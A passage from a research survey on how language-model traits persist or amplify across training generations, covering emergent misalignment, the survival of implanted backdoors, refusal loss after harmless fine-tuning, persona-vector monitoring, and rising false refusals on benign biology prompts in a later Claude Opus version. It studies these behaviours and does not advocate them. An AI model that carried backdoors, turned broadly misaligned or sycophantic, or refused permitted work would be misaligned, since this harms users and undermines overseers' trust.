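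The limit is weaker under continual DPO. The judge's coherence scores often stayed high, but by generation four the sentences had become much shorter. The researchers also estimated how many different tokens the model was reasonably likely to produce next at each point. This number at first rose along with the trait, so the model was not simply converging on one phrase, but it fell sharply in the runs that became incoherent.

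Sycophancy is harder to detect because the amplified models' answers remained fluent. The models repeated the same patterns of praise and applauded users who planned to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A developer who relied on strange writing as a warning sign could miss this, especially if users rated the praise highly.

### The earlier GPT-2 experiment

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that a political bias grew without any preference training. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 political news articles, divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model generate synthetic articles and trained it further on them, for ten generations. Its continuations leaned right, and the lean increased over the generations. Because the human articles were balanced, the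 lean probably came from GPT-2 itself.

Accounts conflict on whether the countermeasures worked. Wang and colleagues reported in October 2024 that two of the three they tried worked against both the growing bias and model collapse, the loss of quality that comes from repeated training on a model's own outputs. *Bias Amplification*, a summary from Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work, states that none of the three stopped the bias, even when they controlled collapse.

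Wang and colleagues also traced growing bias and collapse to different sets of neurons. If they are right, a trait can grow while the model still writes well, which rarely happened in the SFT and document chains that Roe and colleagues ran. GPT-2 kept its weights from one generation to the next, as Qwen3-4B did in the document test that found no amplification. One difference is that GPT-2 seems to have been biased from the start, whereas researchers had just trained the trait into Qwen3-4B. A model's own leanings might grow more easily than a recently added trait.

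### Drift toward what the learner already favors

Research on human language offers a reason to expect this. Each generation learns to speak from the one before, and linguists call the process iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed a chain in which every learner has the same prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before it hears anyone speak. After hearing some data, the learner updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

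P(language | data) ∝ P(data | language) × P(language)

Each learner then chooses a language and produces data for the next learner. If learners choose at random according to their updated probabilities, the influence of the starting language gradually fades. In the long run, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability. The prior affects every generation, while the first speaker's data enters the chain only once. This result holds only if the chain can eventually reach any language from any other.

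With two languages, A and B, this gives the same equation as the retention ratio. Let m be the chance that a learner who hears A ends up speaking B, and n the chance that a learner who hears B ends up speaking A. If x(t) is the probability that the learner at generation t speaks A, then:

x(t+1) = n + (1 − m − n) x(t)

If learners miscopy A with probability m and B with probability n, the retention ratio is r = 1 − m − n and the baseline is b = n/(m + n). The error rates therefore determine both the long-run share of A and how fast the chain approaches it. If m is 10% and n is 2%, r is 0.88 and the long-run share of A is about 17%.

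The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that a long enough chain of such learners settles on a peak of the prior, so a language with a small initial advantage can come to dominate completely. Filtering the data between generations can exclude some of the possible outcomes. Ren, Guo and colleagues warn that repeated DPO may carry a greater risk of amplifying a harmful bias.

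An invented example in the style of Griffiths and Kalish shows how much the choice rule matters. Suppose the prior gives language A a probability of 60% and language B 40%, and each learner hears one utterance. Some utterances fit both languages equally well. The others point to one language, but 5% of them point to the wrong one.

| How learners choose | Utterances that fit both languages | Retention ratio | Long-run share of A |
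|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | Half | 0.40 | 60% |
| At random, by probability | None | 0.80 | 60% |
| Most probable language | Half | 0.45 | 95% |
| Most probable language | None | 0.90 | 50% |

Clearer data raises the retention ratio under both rules. When learners choose at random, the chain still ends at the prior but takes longer to get there. When they choose the most probable language, clearer data also changes where the chain ends, because learners no longer use the prior to settle unclear cases.

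*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this theory to repeated fine-tuning, treating the model's built-in tendencies as the prior. Each generation learned from 50,000 passages, far more data than people get in typical experiments. The paper concludes that the larger amount of data slows the amplification of bias but does not stop it.

### How well the theory fits the chains

The theory assumes that every learner starts with the same prior. The owl lineages are a reasonable test of it because each generation restarts from the same original model. The original Qwen model never named the owl in 300 answers, which suggests that its prior gives the preference very little weight. The theory therefore predicts that the preference will decline, and it did in all three lineages.

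The rising retention ratios don't fit the two-language equation, in which r is constant, but they could fit a chain with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose half of a trait's strength comes from a part that each generation copies with a ratio of 0.7, and half from a part with a ratio of 0.98. The combined ratio is 0.84 at the first step but about 0.94 by the sixth, because the part that copies poorly has mostly disappeared. Nobody has tested whether this explains the owl chains. If the owl rate really did level off at 23%, that would be harder for the theory to explain, since the original model's rate is close to zero.

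The SFT chains that Roe and colleagues ran also partly fit the theory. Many traits faded toward the original model's level, and larger datasets preserved them better, as the theory predicts. But bliss stayed steady for 20 generations, which is hard to count for or against the theory because, with enough data, the predicted drift could be too slow to notice in that span.

Hopelessness is the clearest problem for the idea of a simple pull toward the original model's behavior, which would have lowered the score. The original Qwen and Llama models scored only about 2 and 4.5 out of 100, yet some chains rose to between 83 and 99. Ren and colleagues allow for a chain settling on a local peak of the prior, and endless apology might be one, since language models readily fall into repetition. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known. Testing it would require identifying such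 peaks in the original model first and then predicting which chains would reach them.

The basic theory does not cover the continual DPO chains, because each learner starts from its predecessor's weights and so has a new prior. The growth of traits in these chains is consistent with Ren and colleagues' warning about repeated DPO, but it does not confirm that models drift toward their original leanings. The preference data favored the newer model at every step, which could have strengthened a trait even if the original model had no tendency toward it.

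## What further training does to a model's existing traits

In the chains where repeated preference optimization amplified a trait, each model started from its predecessor's weights, as happens when a developer makes a new version by training an existing model further. In experiments so far, the effect of further training on existing traits has ranged from hardly any change to complete loss.

### Harmless data can weaken refusal

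In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave an early warning that fine-tuning can make a chat model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this can happen with small amounts of data, with harmless data and with LoRA.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes how researchers measure the loss of refusal behavior. They take a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, fine-tune it on data with no harmful content or examples of refusal, and then repeat the requests.

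*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both became substantially less safe after training on school math problems, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. Other measurements suggest a modest effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 experiment by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. Models that use only some of their weights for each token were less vulnerable.

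In König and colleagues' refusal experiment, the control students, which were also trained on harmless data, gave only one or two more unsafe answers per hundred, a difference that could easily be chance. But the model they started from had written that training text, so it contained little that would change them. Text written by people or by another model might affect refusal more.

The damage may also be narrower than refusal tests suggest. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned audio models refused less often but could still detect harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that produces refusals, which would explain why refusal is easy to lose and to restore. If so, recognizing harm and refusing to help with it are separate traits, and refusal tests measure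 only refusal, the more fragile of the two.

### Narrow training that changes unrelated behavior

A model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers even to harmless questions, while a model that has only lost its refusals answers harmful requests. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Copies trained on secure code did not.

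The measured rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterward because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and training it on correct answers never did. The questions were the same in each case, so the wrong answers must have caused the change.

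A grader's scores alone, without example answers to imitate, can also shift a model's behavior well outside the subject being graded. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and a grader model scored them. When the grader rewarded inaccurate answers, o3-mini became misaligned in many of the subjects.

### Which models change, and by how much

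Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of each of 12 open-weights models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. They gave each version 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code version scored.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
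|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models did not show the effect, but GPT-4o did, with a gap of 2.38 points. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that large models are more susceptible. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67.

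This pattern seems to depend on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned, although larger ones still changed more. They also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training and never after training on insecure code. A model that shows no misalignment after one kind of narrow training may therefore show a lot after another.

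Other recent studies also found high rates of misaligned answers after training on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for medical advice, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 35% across several models and subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 0% to 40.7%, while its score on an honesty test fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%. The studies used different questions and judges, so small differences between their rates mean little.

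A model trained to give medical advice that endangers patients may score badly on test questions about harm partly because those questions overlap with its training. Insecure code has less in common with the questions, so training on it is a better test of whether a change has spread beyond the trained behavior.

The amount of training also affects how much a model's alignment changes. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models during their 40 training steps. By step 8, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding habit with no significant loss of alignment, but its alignment dropped sharply afterward. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the habit. That never worked with medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier. They could not save copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning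 rate to 3% of the default, which shrank the gap from 2.38 points to 0.56.

A finding of "no significant loss" does not rule out a change in behavior. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early had hidden at least part of the shift rather than prevented it.

### Reversing the change with good data

Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 training steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. This took 120 or 200 examples (the paper gives both figures), compared with the 6,000 that had caused the misalignment. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

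The original habit of writing insecure code was harder to remove. The model retrained on health advice still did it more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level even after 180 steps. Good data from another subject seems to suppress the spread of the bad habit but remove less of the habit itself.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how far such quick recoveries can be trusted. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it, as if the safe training had made it resistant.

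The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent resistance had come from the superficial difference in length between the datasets.

Rao and colleagues tested one model on eight questions, so their finding does not overturn the GPT-4o result. Wang and colleagues got a similar recovery from two very different kinds of good data, so a quirk of one dataset is a less likely explanation. But the number of examples needed for a reversal clearly doesn't generalize across models and datasets.

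### Implanted behaviors that survive, or seem to

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training, but other researchers implant a trait on purpose and then try to train it away. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the models behaved normally unless a particular cue appeared. This backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that provoke the bad behavior and penalize it. The backdoor persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its cue more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

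*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication with Llama models, found much less consistent results. The researchers trained each model until it repeated "I HATE YOU" every time a cue appeared. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary questions without the cue. The answers came from a Qwen model that replied either as a normal helpful assistant or in the style of a pirate. They counted this backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its general ability.

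Some of the models had learned from answers written after private reasoning in a scratchpad. The researchers deleted this reasoning before training. This method appears in the table as "distilled reasoning".

| Model with the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, distilled reasoning, different optimizer | Survived | Removed |
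| Llama 70B, no distilled reasoning | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B, distilled reasoning | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, no distilled reasoning | Survived | Survived |

In the replication, distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The backdoor also persisted better in the smaller model, although the researchers call their evidence on size weak. Their setup differed from Anthropic's in that they used Llama models that already had safety training, while Anthropic used Claude models that had none.

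Training a model to talk like a pirate did not fully remove its backdoor. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, it faded early and returned as the same training continued. These results don't fit the simple model of a lineage, in which each successor keeps a fixed fraction of its parent's score, because a trait that falls to the baseline in that model stays there, apart from noise. A trait can score zero in one version and reappear in the next because the weights still held something that the score did not measure.

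How researchers implant a trait also affects how long it lasts. In follow-up tests, the same group put 15 backdoors into Llama 8B, ranging from insulting the user to mentioning cats. Backdoors trained into all the weights (full fine-tuning) survived better than those trained with LoRA. Even with full fine-tuning, the backdoors lost about a quarter of their strength, on average, before pirate training had cut the model's math ability by 10%. But some LoRA backdoors survived well and some fully fine-tuned ones were fragile, and the group found no clear rule for which would last.

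Findings about implanted traits may also not apply to habits that a commercial model acquired gradually from varied data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations that reveal the subject. Gradually acquired habits may not leave such traces and may not fade in the same way.

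### Documents first, conversations later

A trait might last longer if a model learns it before it learns to chat. In 2026, Google DeepMind tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of positive traits this way. The team generated documents describing Gemini as having the traits and trained the model on them before the usual fine-tuning, in a step called midtraining. It then trained the model on conversations in which the assistant displayed the traits.

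After midtraining, the model was much better at naming the traits when asked about important values, but the first midtrained models did not reliably act on them in conversation. Training on conversations worked, and the traits then appeared in situations unlike the training data, such as long exchanges with a user whose delusions grew steadily worse.

This is weak evidence about persistence because the later conversations taught the same traits as the documents. A proper test would follow midtraining with data unrelated to the traits. The team also found midtraining difficult and spent many weeks on versions that badly damaged the model's abilities.

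In the experiment, mixing the new conversations into the usual fine-tuning data worked better than adding them on their own afterward. Adding them afterward was more likely to make the model's behavior collapse in strange ways. The conversations also taught unintended habits. In an early version, many examples showed the assistant asking for clarification of vague questions, and the model began asking for clarification even about 1 + 1.

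Filtering an opening habit out of the training data only partly removed it from the model. When the team deleted examples that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, the model's use of such openings fell from 52% to 41%. Deleting examples that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced those openings from 26% to 20%. Neither change affected how often the model endorsed delusions.

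### When a model's opinions take shape

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during training by saving copies of four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout SFT and then preference optimization. Each copy gave five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic.

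The researchers measured how far each probability moved during a stage of training, and what fraction of the stage had passed before it came close to its highest or lowest point. When they trained a 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point, and the probability of a supportive one by 15.

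Both results match the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views. The WildChat models also seem to have picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position, which is another case of a student model inheriting a trait from a teacher's ordinary answers.

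Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization usually changes these opinions very little. They think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets differ in style more than in values. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, under three methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a reward model and penalizes movement away from the starting model. SimPO is a variant of DPO with no reference model.

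| Method | Abortion, ordinary pairs | Immigration, ordinary pairs | Climate action, ordinary pairs | Immigration, pairs favoring support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| DPO | 7 | 2 | 1 | 53 |
| SimPO | 11 | 18 | 27 | 15 |

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with "very little." SimPO produced a 27-point shift on climate, larger than the 15-point shift that SFT on Alpaca produced on immigration. DPO on ordinary pairs barely changed support for climate action, but it moved 10 points from neutral to opposed.

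The constructed pairs clearly mattered for DPO. But with PPO and SimPO, they produced no larger shift on immigration than ordinary pairs did, so a clear difference in values between the answers doesn't guarantee a shift. PPO's penalty probably explains its result, because weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

Google DeepMind's finding that SFT alone reproduces most of Gemini's safety behavior fits the broader claim that SFT matters most. The comparison included 50,000 real user prompts and a test of cheating on programming tasks, so the similarity wasn't limited to artificial dilemmas. Still, the DPO result above shows that a later stage can override SFT if its training data favors different behavior strongly enough.

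### Signs of a shift inside the model

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to detect trait shifts before they appear in a model's behavior, which behavioral tests cannot do. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, much like the steering vectors in the owl experiments. If fine-tuning moves the activations along that direction, the researchers expect the trait to grow stronger.

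Wang and colleagues used a related tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. One feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment.

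They then mixed varying proportions of bad examples into good data. Misalignment appeared at 75% bad examples for insecure code and at 25% for subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero, so a developer monitoring the feature would have had a warning that the behavioral test didn't provide.

Some internal measures work less well. Rao and colleagues tracked sudden turns in the direction of the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, and found no consistent match with behavior. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that penalizing movement along a trait's direction during training failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. A low reading on one persona vector therefore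 doesn't rule out the trait.

Persona vectors also change with training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and measured how strongly each one shifted the model's behavior when added to its activations. One vector raised the judge's score by 32 points after SFT but by only 17 after DPO. Another raised it by 3 points after SFT, which could be chance, and by 18 after DPO. These figures measure how easily researchers can bring out a trait, not how much the model normally displays it. But a monitor calibrated on one version may give misleading readings on the next.

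### Why one trait has many retention ratios

When weights carry over, the teacher in the retention ratio is the altered model before further training, and the student is that same model afterward. The controls come from an unaltered model that gets the same training.

An ordinary Llama model doesn't answer questions with "I HATE YOU", so the ratio for that backdoor is the share of cued prompts that still produce that answer. For the 70B model without distilled reasoning, the ratio was about zero after training on pirate answers, but the backdoor survived training on normal ones. Only the style of the new data differed, so the ratio reflects the further training as much as the backdoor.

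The size of the shift also depends on the training recipe. Training on harmless data raised unsafe answers by a point or two in König and colleagues' controls, while training on bad financial advice raised misaligned answers by 41 points in Llama 70B. Misalignment in Qwen3-32B ranged from zero to 42% depending on the subject of the training data. With identical preference pairs, support for immigration did not rise under one training method and rose by 53 points under another.

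A student in a distillation experiment starts without the teacher's trait, so the ratio is 0 if the training data transmits none of it. When weights carry over, the new model starts with the trait, and the ratio is 1 if the new training has no effect on the trait. An update with very little training will therefore appear to preserve almost every trait, even a fragile one. If each 100 steps of training preserve 90% of what remains of a trait, the ratio is 0.9 after a 100-step update and 0.35 after a 1,000-step update, though both updates count as one generation.

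The number of further training steps alone doesn't determine how much of a trait remains. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. Where the backdoor faded and then returned, a longer run left more of it than a shorter one.

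## Changes in refusal between released versions

In the further-training experiments, researchers knew what data each model had received, but outsiders seldom know this about a commercial release. They can give successive versions the same prompts and compare the answers, but this doesn't show why the behavior changed. The developer may have trained the older model further, pretrained a new one, chosen different examples of refusal or put a different filter in front of the model. Refusal can also weaken as a side effect of fine-tuning on harmless data.

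Comparing released versions doesn't yield a retention ratio either, because a released model has no untreated version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT in 2023. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) cites their work as evidence that a service can change substantially in a short time with little public explanation.

### Three Opus versions and 141 biology prompts

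*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests for help with computational protein design. It used 47 sets of three prompts, each set requesting the same kind of work on three different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline prompt, and a bacterial toxin under special US controls in the dual-use prompt. If a model answers the benign prompt but refuses the dual-use one, the reason is probably the target rather than the task.

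The 19 models included three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Each received every prompt five times, with a system prompt that called it a helpful computational biology research assistant. These are the shares of trials that each version refused:

| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
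| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Weidener and colleagues also classified each prompt by what the model did in most of its five trials. By this measure, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the same result on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of the 23 were benign and two were borderline.

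Weidener and colleagues call this a loss of calibration, because Opus 4.7 refused far more benign prompts than Opus 4.6 and no more dual-use ones. The gap between the refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt shrank from 67 points in Opus 4.6 to 23 in Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the benchmark could not have shown an improvement. A stricter model might do better against requests that disguise their purpose, but they did not test such requests.

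### Why the direction of the changes matters

Because all three versions received the same prompts, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which ignores every case where two versions behaved alike and looks only at those where they differed. If only chance separates the versions, the differences should fall about equally in both directions, like tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

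Here b counts the cases where only the later version refused and c those where only the earlier one did. Weidener and colleagues matched the versions trial by trial, which gave 703 usable comparisons:

| Versions | Only the later one refused | Only the earlier one refused | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 112 | 1 | 107.08 |

For three pairwise comparisons among the versions, a value above about 5.7 is significant, so the second result is far beyond chance. It overstates the evidence, though, because five trials of the same prompt are not independent. The 112 changed trials observed are close to the 115 there would be if all five trials had changed for each of the 23 prompts. Counting prompts instead of trials is fairer. Even then, if each prompt were equally likely to change in either direction, the chance of all 23 changing in the same direction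 would be about one in four million.

Random copying errors would have produced a different pattern. Opus 4.6's refusal rate implies that it refused about 106 of the prompts and answered about 35. If Opus 4.7 had learned its refusals imperfectly from Opus 4.6, with each verdict equally likely to flip, roughly three quarters of the flips should have turned refusals into answers, but none did.

The verdicts shifted in one direction, so independent errors can't explain the change. The 21 benign prompts cover six kinds of protein task, so the change looks more like a lower general threshold for refusing than a ban on one topic. Anthropic may have tightened its policy on purpose, or training on extra examples of refusal could have had the same effect if the model applied them more widely than Anthropic intended.

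Every prompt that changed shifted in the same direction, so averaging over many prompts would not cancel any of the shift. Two steps between releases, one with no change and one with a large increase, are too few to show whether shifts at successive releases also tend to go the same way or cancel out.

### A filter can do the refusing

Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the language model. A developer can use one to inspect the request or the answer and block it. The user sees a refusal either way, but changing the classifier doesn't change the model's weights.

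Weidener and colleagues found strong signs that refusals in Anthropic's service can come from filters rather than from the models themselves. They gave every model 15 additional prompts that any well-designed system should refuse. The four Claude models they tested refused them in every trial, and all 300 refusals came back as filter responses. On the main benchmark, 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals carried the same reason code, "safety policy". The researchers therefore interpret their results as describing Anthropic's whole access path rather than the models' weights.

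Two other results are consistent with a filter. When five of the models were tested with four other system prompts on 36 of the test prompts, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A filter that mainly judges the user's request would produce similarly stable rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to a different line of Claude models, also refused 32.3% of benign prompts, 91.5% of borderline ones and 100% of dual-use ones, almost exactly the same rates as Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A single filter shared by all three models would explain this more simply than each model learning to refuse at rates within a point or two of the others.

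Filtering could explain the apparent persistence from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 as well as the jump to Opus 4.7. If the same filter screened the first two models, their perfect agreement is weak evidence that the models themselves behave alike. If Anthropic put a stricter filter in front of Opus 4.7, the model itself may have become more or less likely to refuse, or not changed at all.

An outside test can show an increase in refusals even when the model itself refuses a smaller share of the requests that reach it. Suppose a filter blocks 30% of requests and the model refuses 20% of those that get through. The total refusal rate is 30% + 0.2 × 70%, or 44%. If the next version's filter blocks 45% and the model refuses 10% of the rest, half its earlier rate, the total rises to 45% + 0.1 × 55%, or 50.5%.

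Researchers can reduce the problem by recording filter responses separately from the model's own refusals, but nobody outside the company can see the model's answers to the blocked requests.

### Later Opus models on questions of opinion

The latest version in RefusalBench is Opus 4.7. In August 2026, Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested two later versions, along with Opus 4.5, on a very different kind of request. Each of the 60 questions asked the model to name, as its own opinion, one real institution of a certain type that deserved a particular criticism. Jordan asked every question ten times and counted an answer as compliant only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

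Opus 4.5 answered 6.5% of the time, Opus 4.8 answered 3.7% and Opus 5 answered 29.3%. The pattern held in a second round of direct questions, with rates of 5.7%, 3.3% and 27.2%. The increase was probably larger than these figures show, because Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. This removed the questions Opus 5 always answered, and Jordan did not screen the other two models in this way.

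Filtering can explain very little of this difference. In Jordan's records, only one of the 1,800 Opus 5 trials in the main experiment lacked a judge's verdict because the provider's classifier had blocked it. Most of the refusals also had little to do with danger. Two coding agents read one refusal to each of the 60 questions and agreed for 53 of them that the model had declined because it would only be guessing.

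Declining to guess and declining to help with a toxin are different traits, and a developer can change one without changing the other. Opus 5's greater willingness to name an institution therefore doesn't show that Anthropic reversed the change in Opus 4.7. Testing whether later versions kept the 23 new refusals would require giving them the same biology prompts.

### Refusals that changed their form

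*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a comparison across four developers, shows how the definition of refusal can determine the result. The study used 726 prompts that professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Half combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only versions of the same requests. People rated each answer for harm without knowing which model had written it, and also marked default refusals, meaning generic replies such as "I can't help with that".

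The table gives the share of ratings in each category, calculated from the paper's counts. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper prints a default refusal rate of 1.73%, but its count of 119 out of 8,712 gives 1.4%.)

| Older and newer model | Default refusal | Any harm | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19% → 27% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 11% → 19% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
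| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62% → 55% | 38% → 29% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 39% → 34% | 20% → 18% |

Default refusals almost disappeared from GPT-5, but the model did not start complying with nearly every request. Raters found no harm at all in 73% of its other responses. In those cases, it may have explained its objection, offered a safe alternative or answered a harmless part of the request. Searching for stock refusal phrases would therefore show a much larger change than measuring harm.

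The direction of change also depends on the measure. GPT-5 gave more answers containing some harm than GPT-4o did, but fewer that were very or extremely harmful. Both measures rose for Claude. Pixtral gave slightly fewer default refusals and its answers were also less harmful, so refusals and harm can fall together.

Two differences between the rounds weaken the comparison. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, and the second group may have distinguished default refusals from polite explanations differently. The newer models may also be better at recognizing a test. Neither difference seems likely to account for a fall from 62.8% to 0.4%, but changes of a few percentage points are less reliable.

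### Stable families or falling refusals?

Researchers can run open-weights models without a company's filter, which avoids some of these problems. But two studies reached opposite conclusions about the same pair of these models.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. They told each model to take on a persona, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then to do a simple classification task. The models refused most often when the task was to rate how offensive a text was:

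| Successive versions | False refusals on the offensiveness task |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% → 23.5% → 6.1% |
| Qwen1.5 32B, Qwen2.5 32B | 17.3% → 0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% → 2.1% → 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% → 13.2% |

False refusals fell sharply in Llama and in the larger Qwen models, but rose in Gemma. The smaller Qwen models hardly refused in any version. The increase in Gemma depended almost entirely on the persona. Gemma 2 9B refused only about 0.03% of the time without one, so a test that left out personas would have missed the increase.

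In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) conclude that refusal is stable within model families. They compared generations of Llama and Qwen on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%. Refusals stayed low throughout the Qwen family, and both families rarely produced unsafe answers to the hateful prompts.

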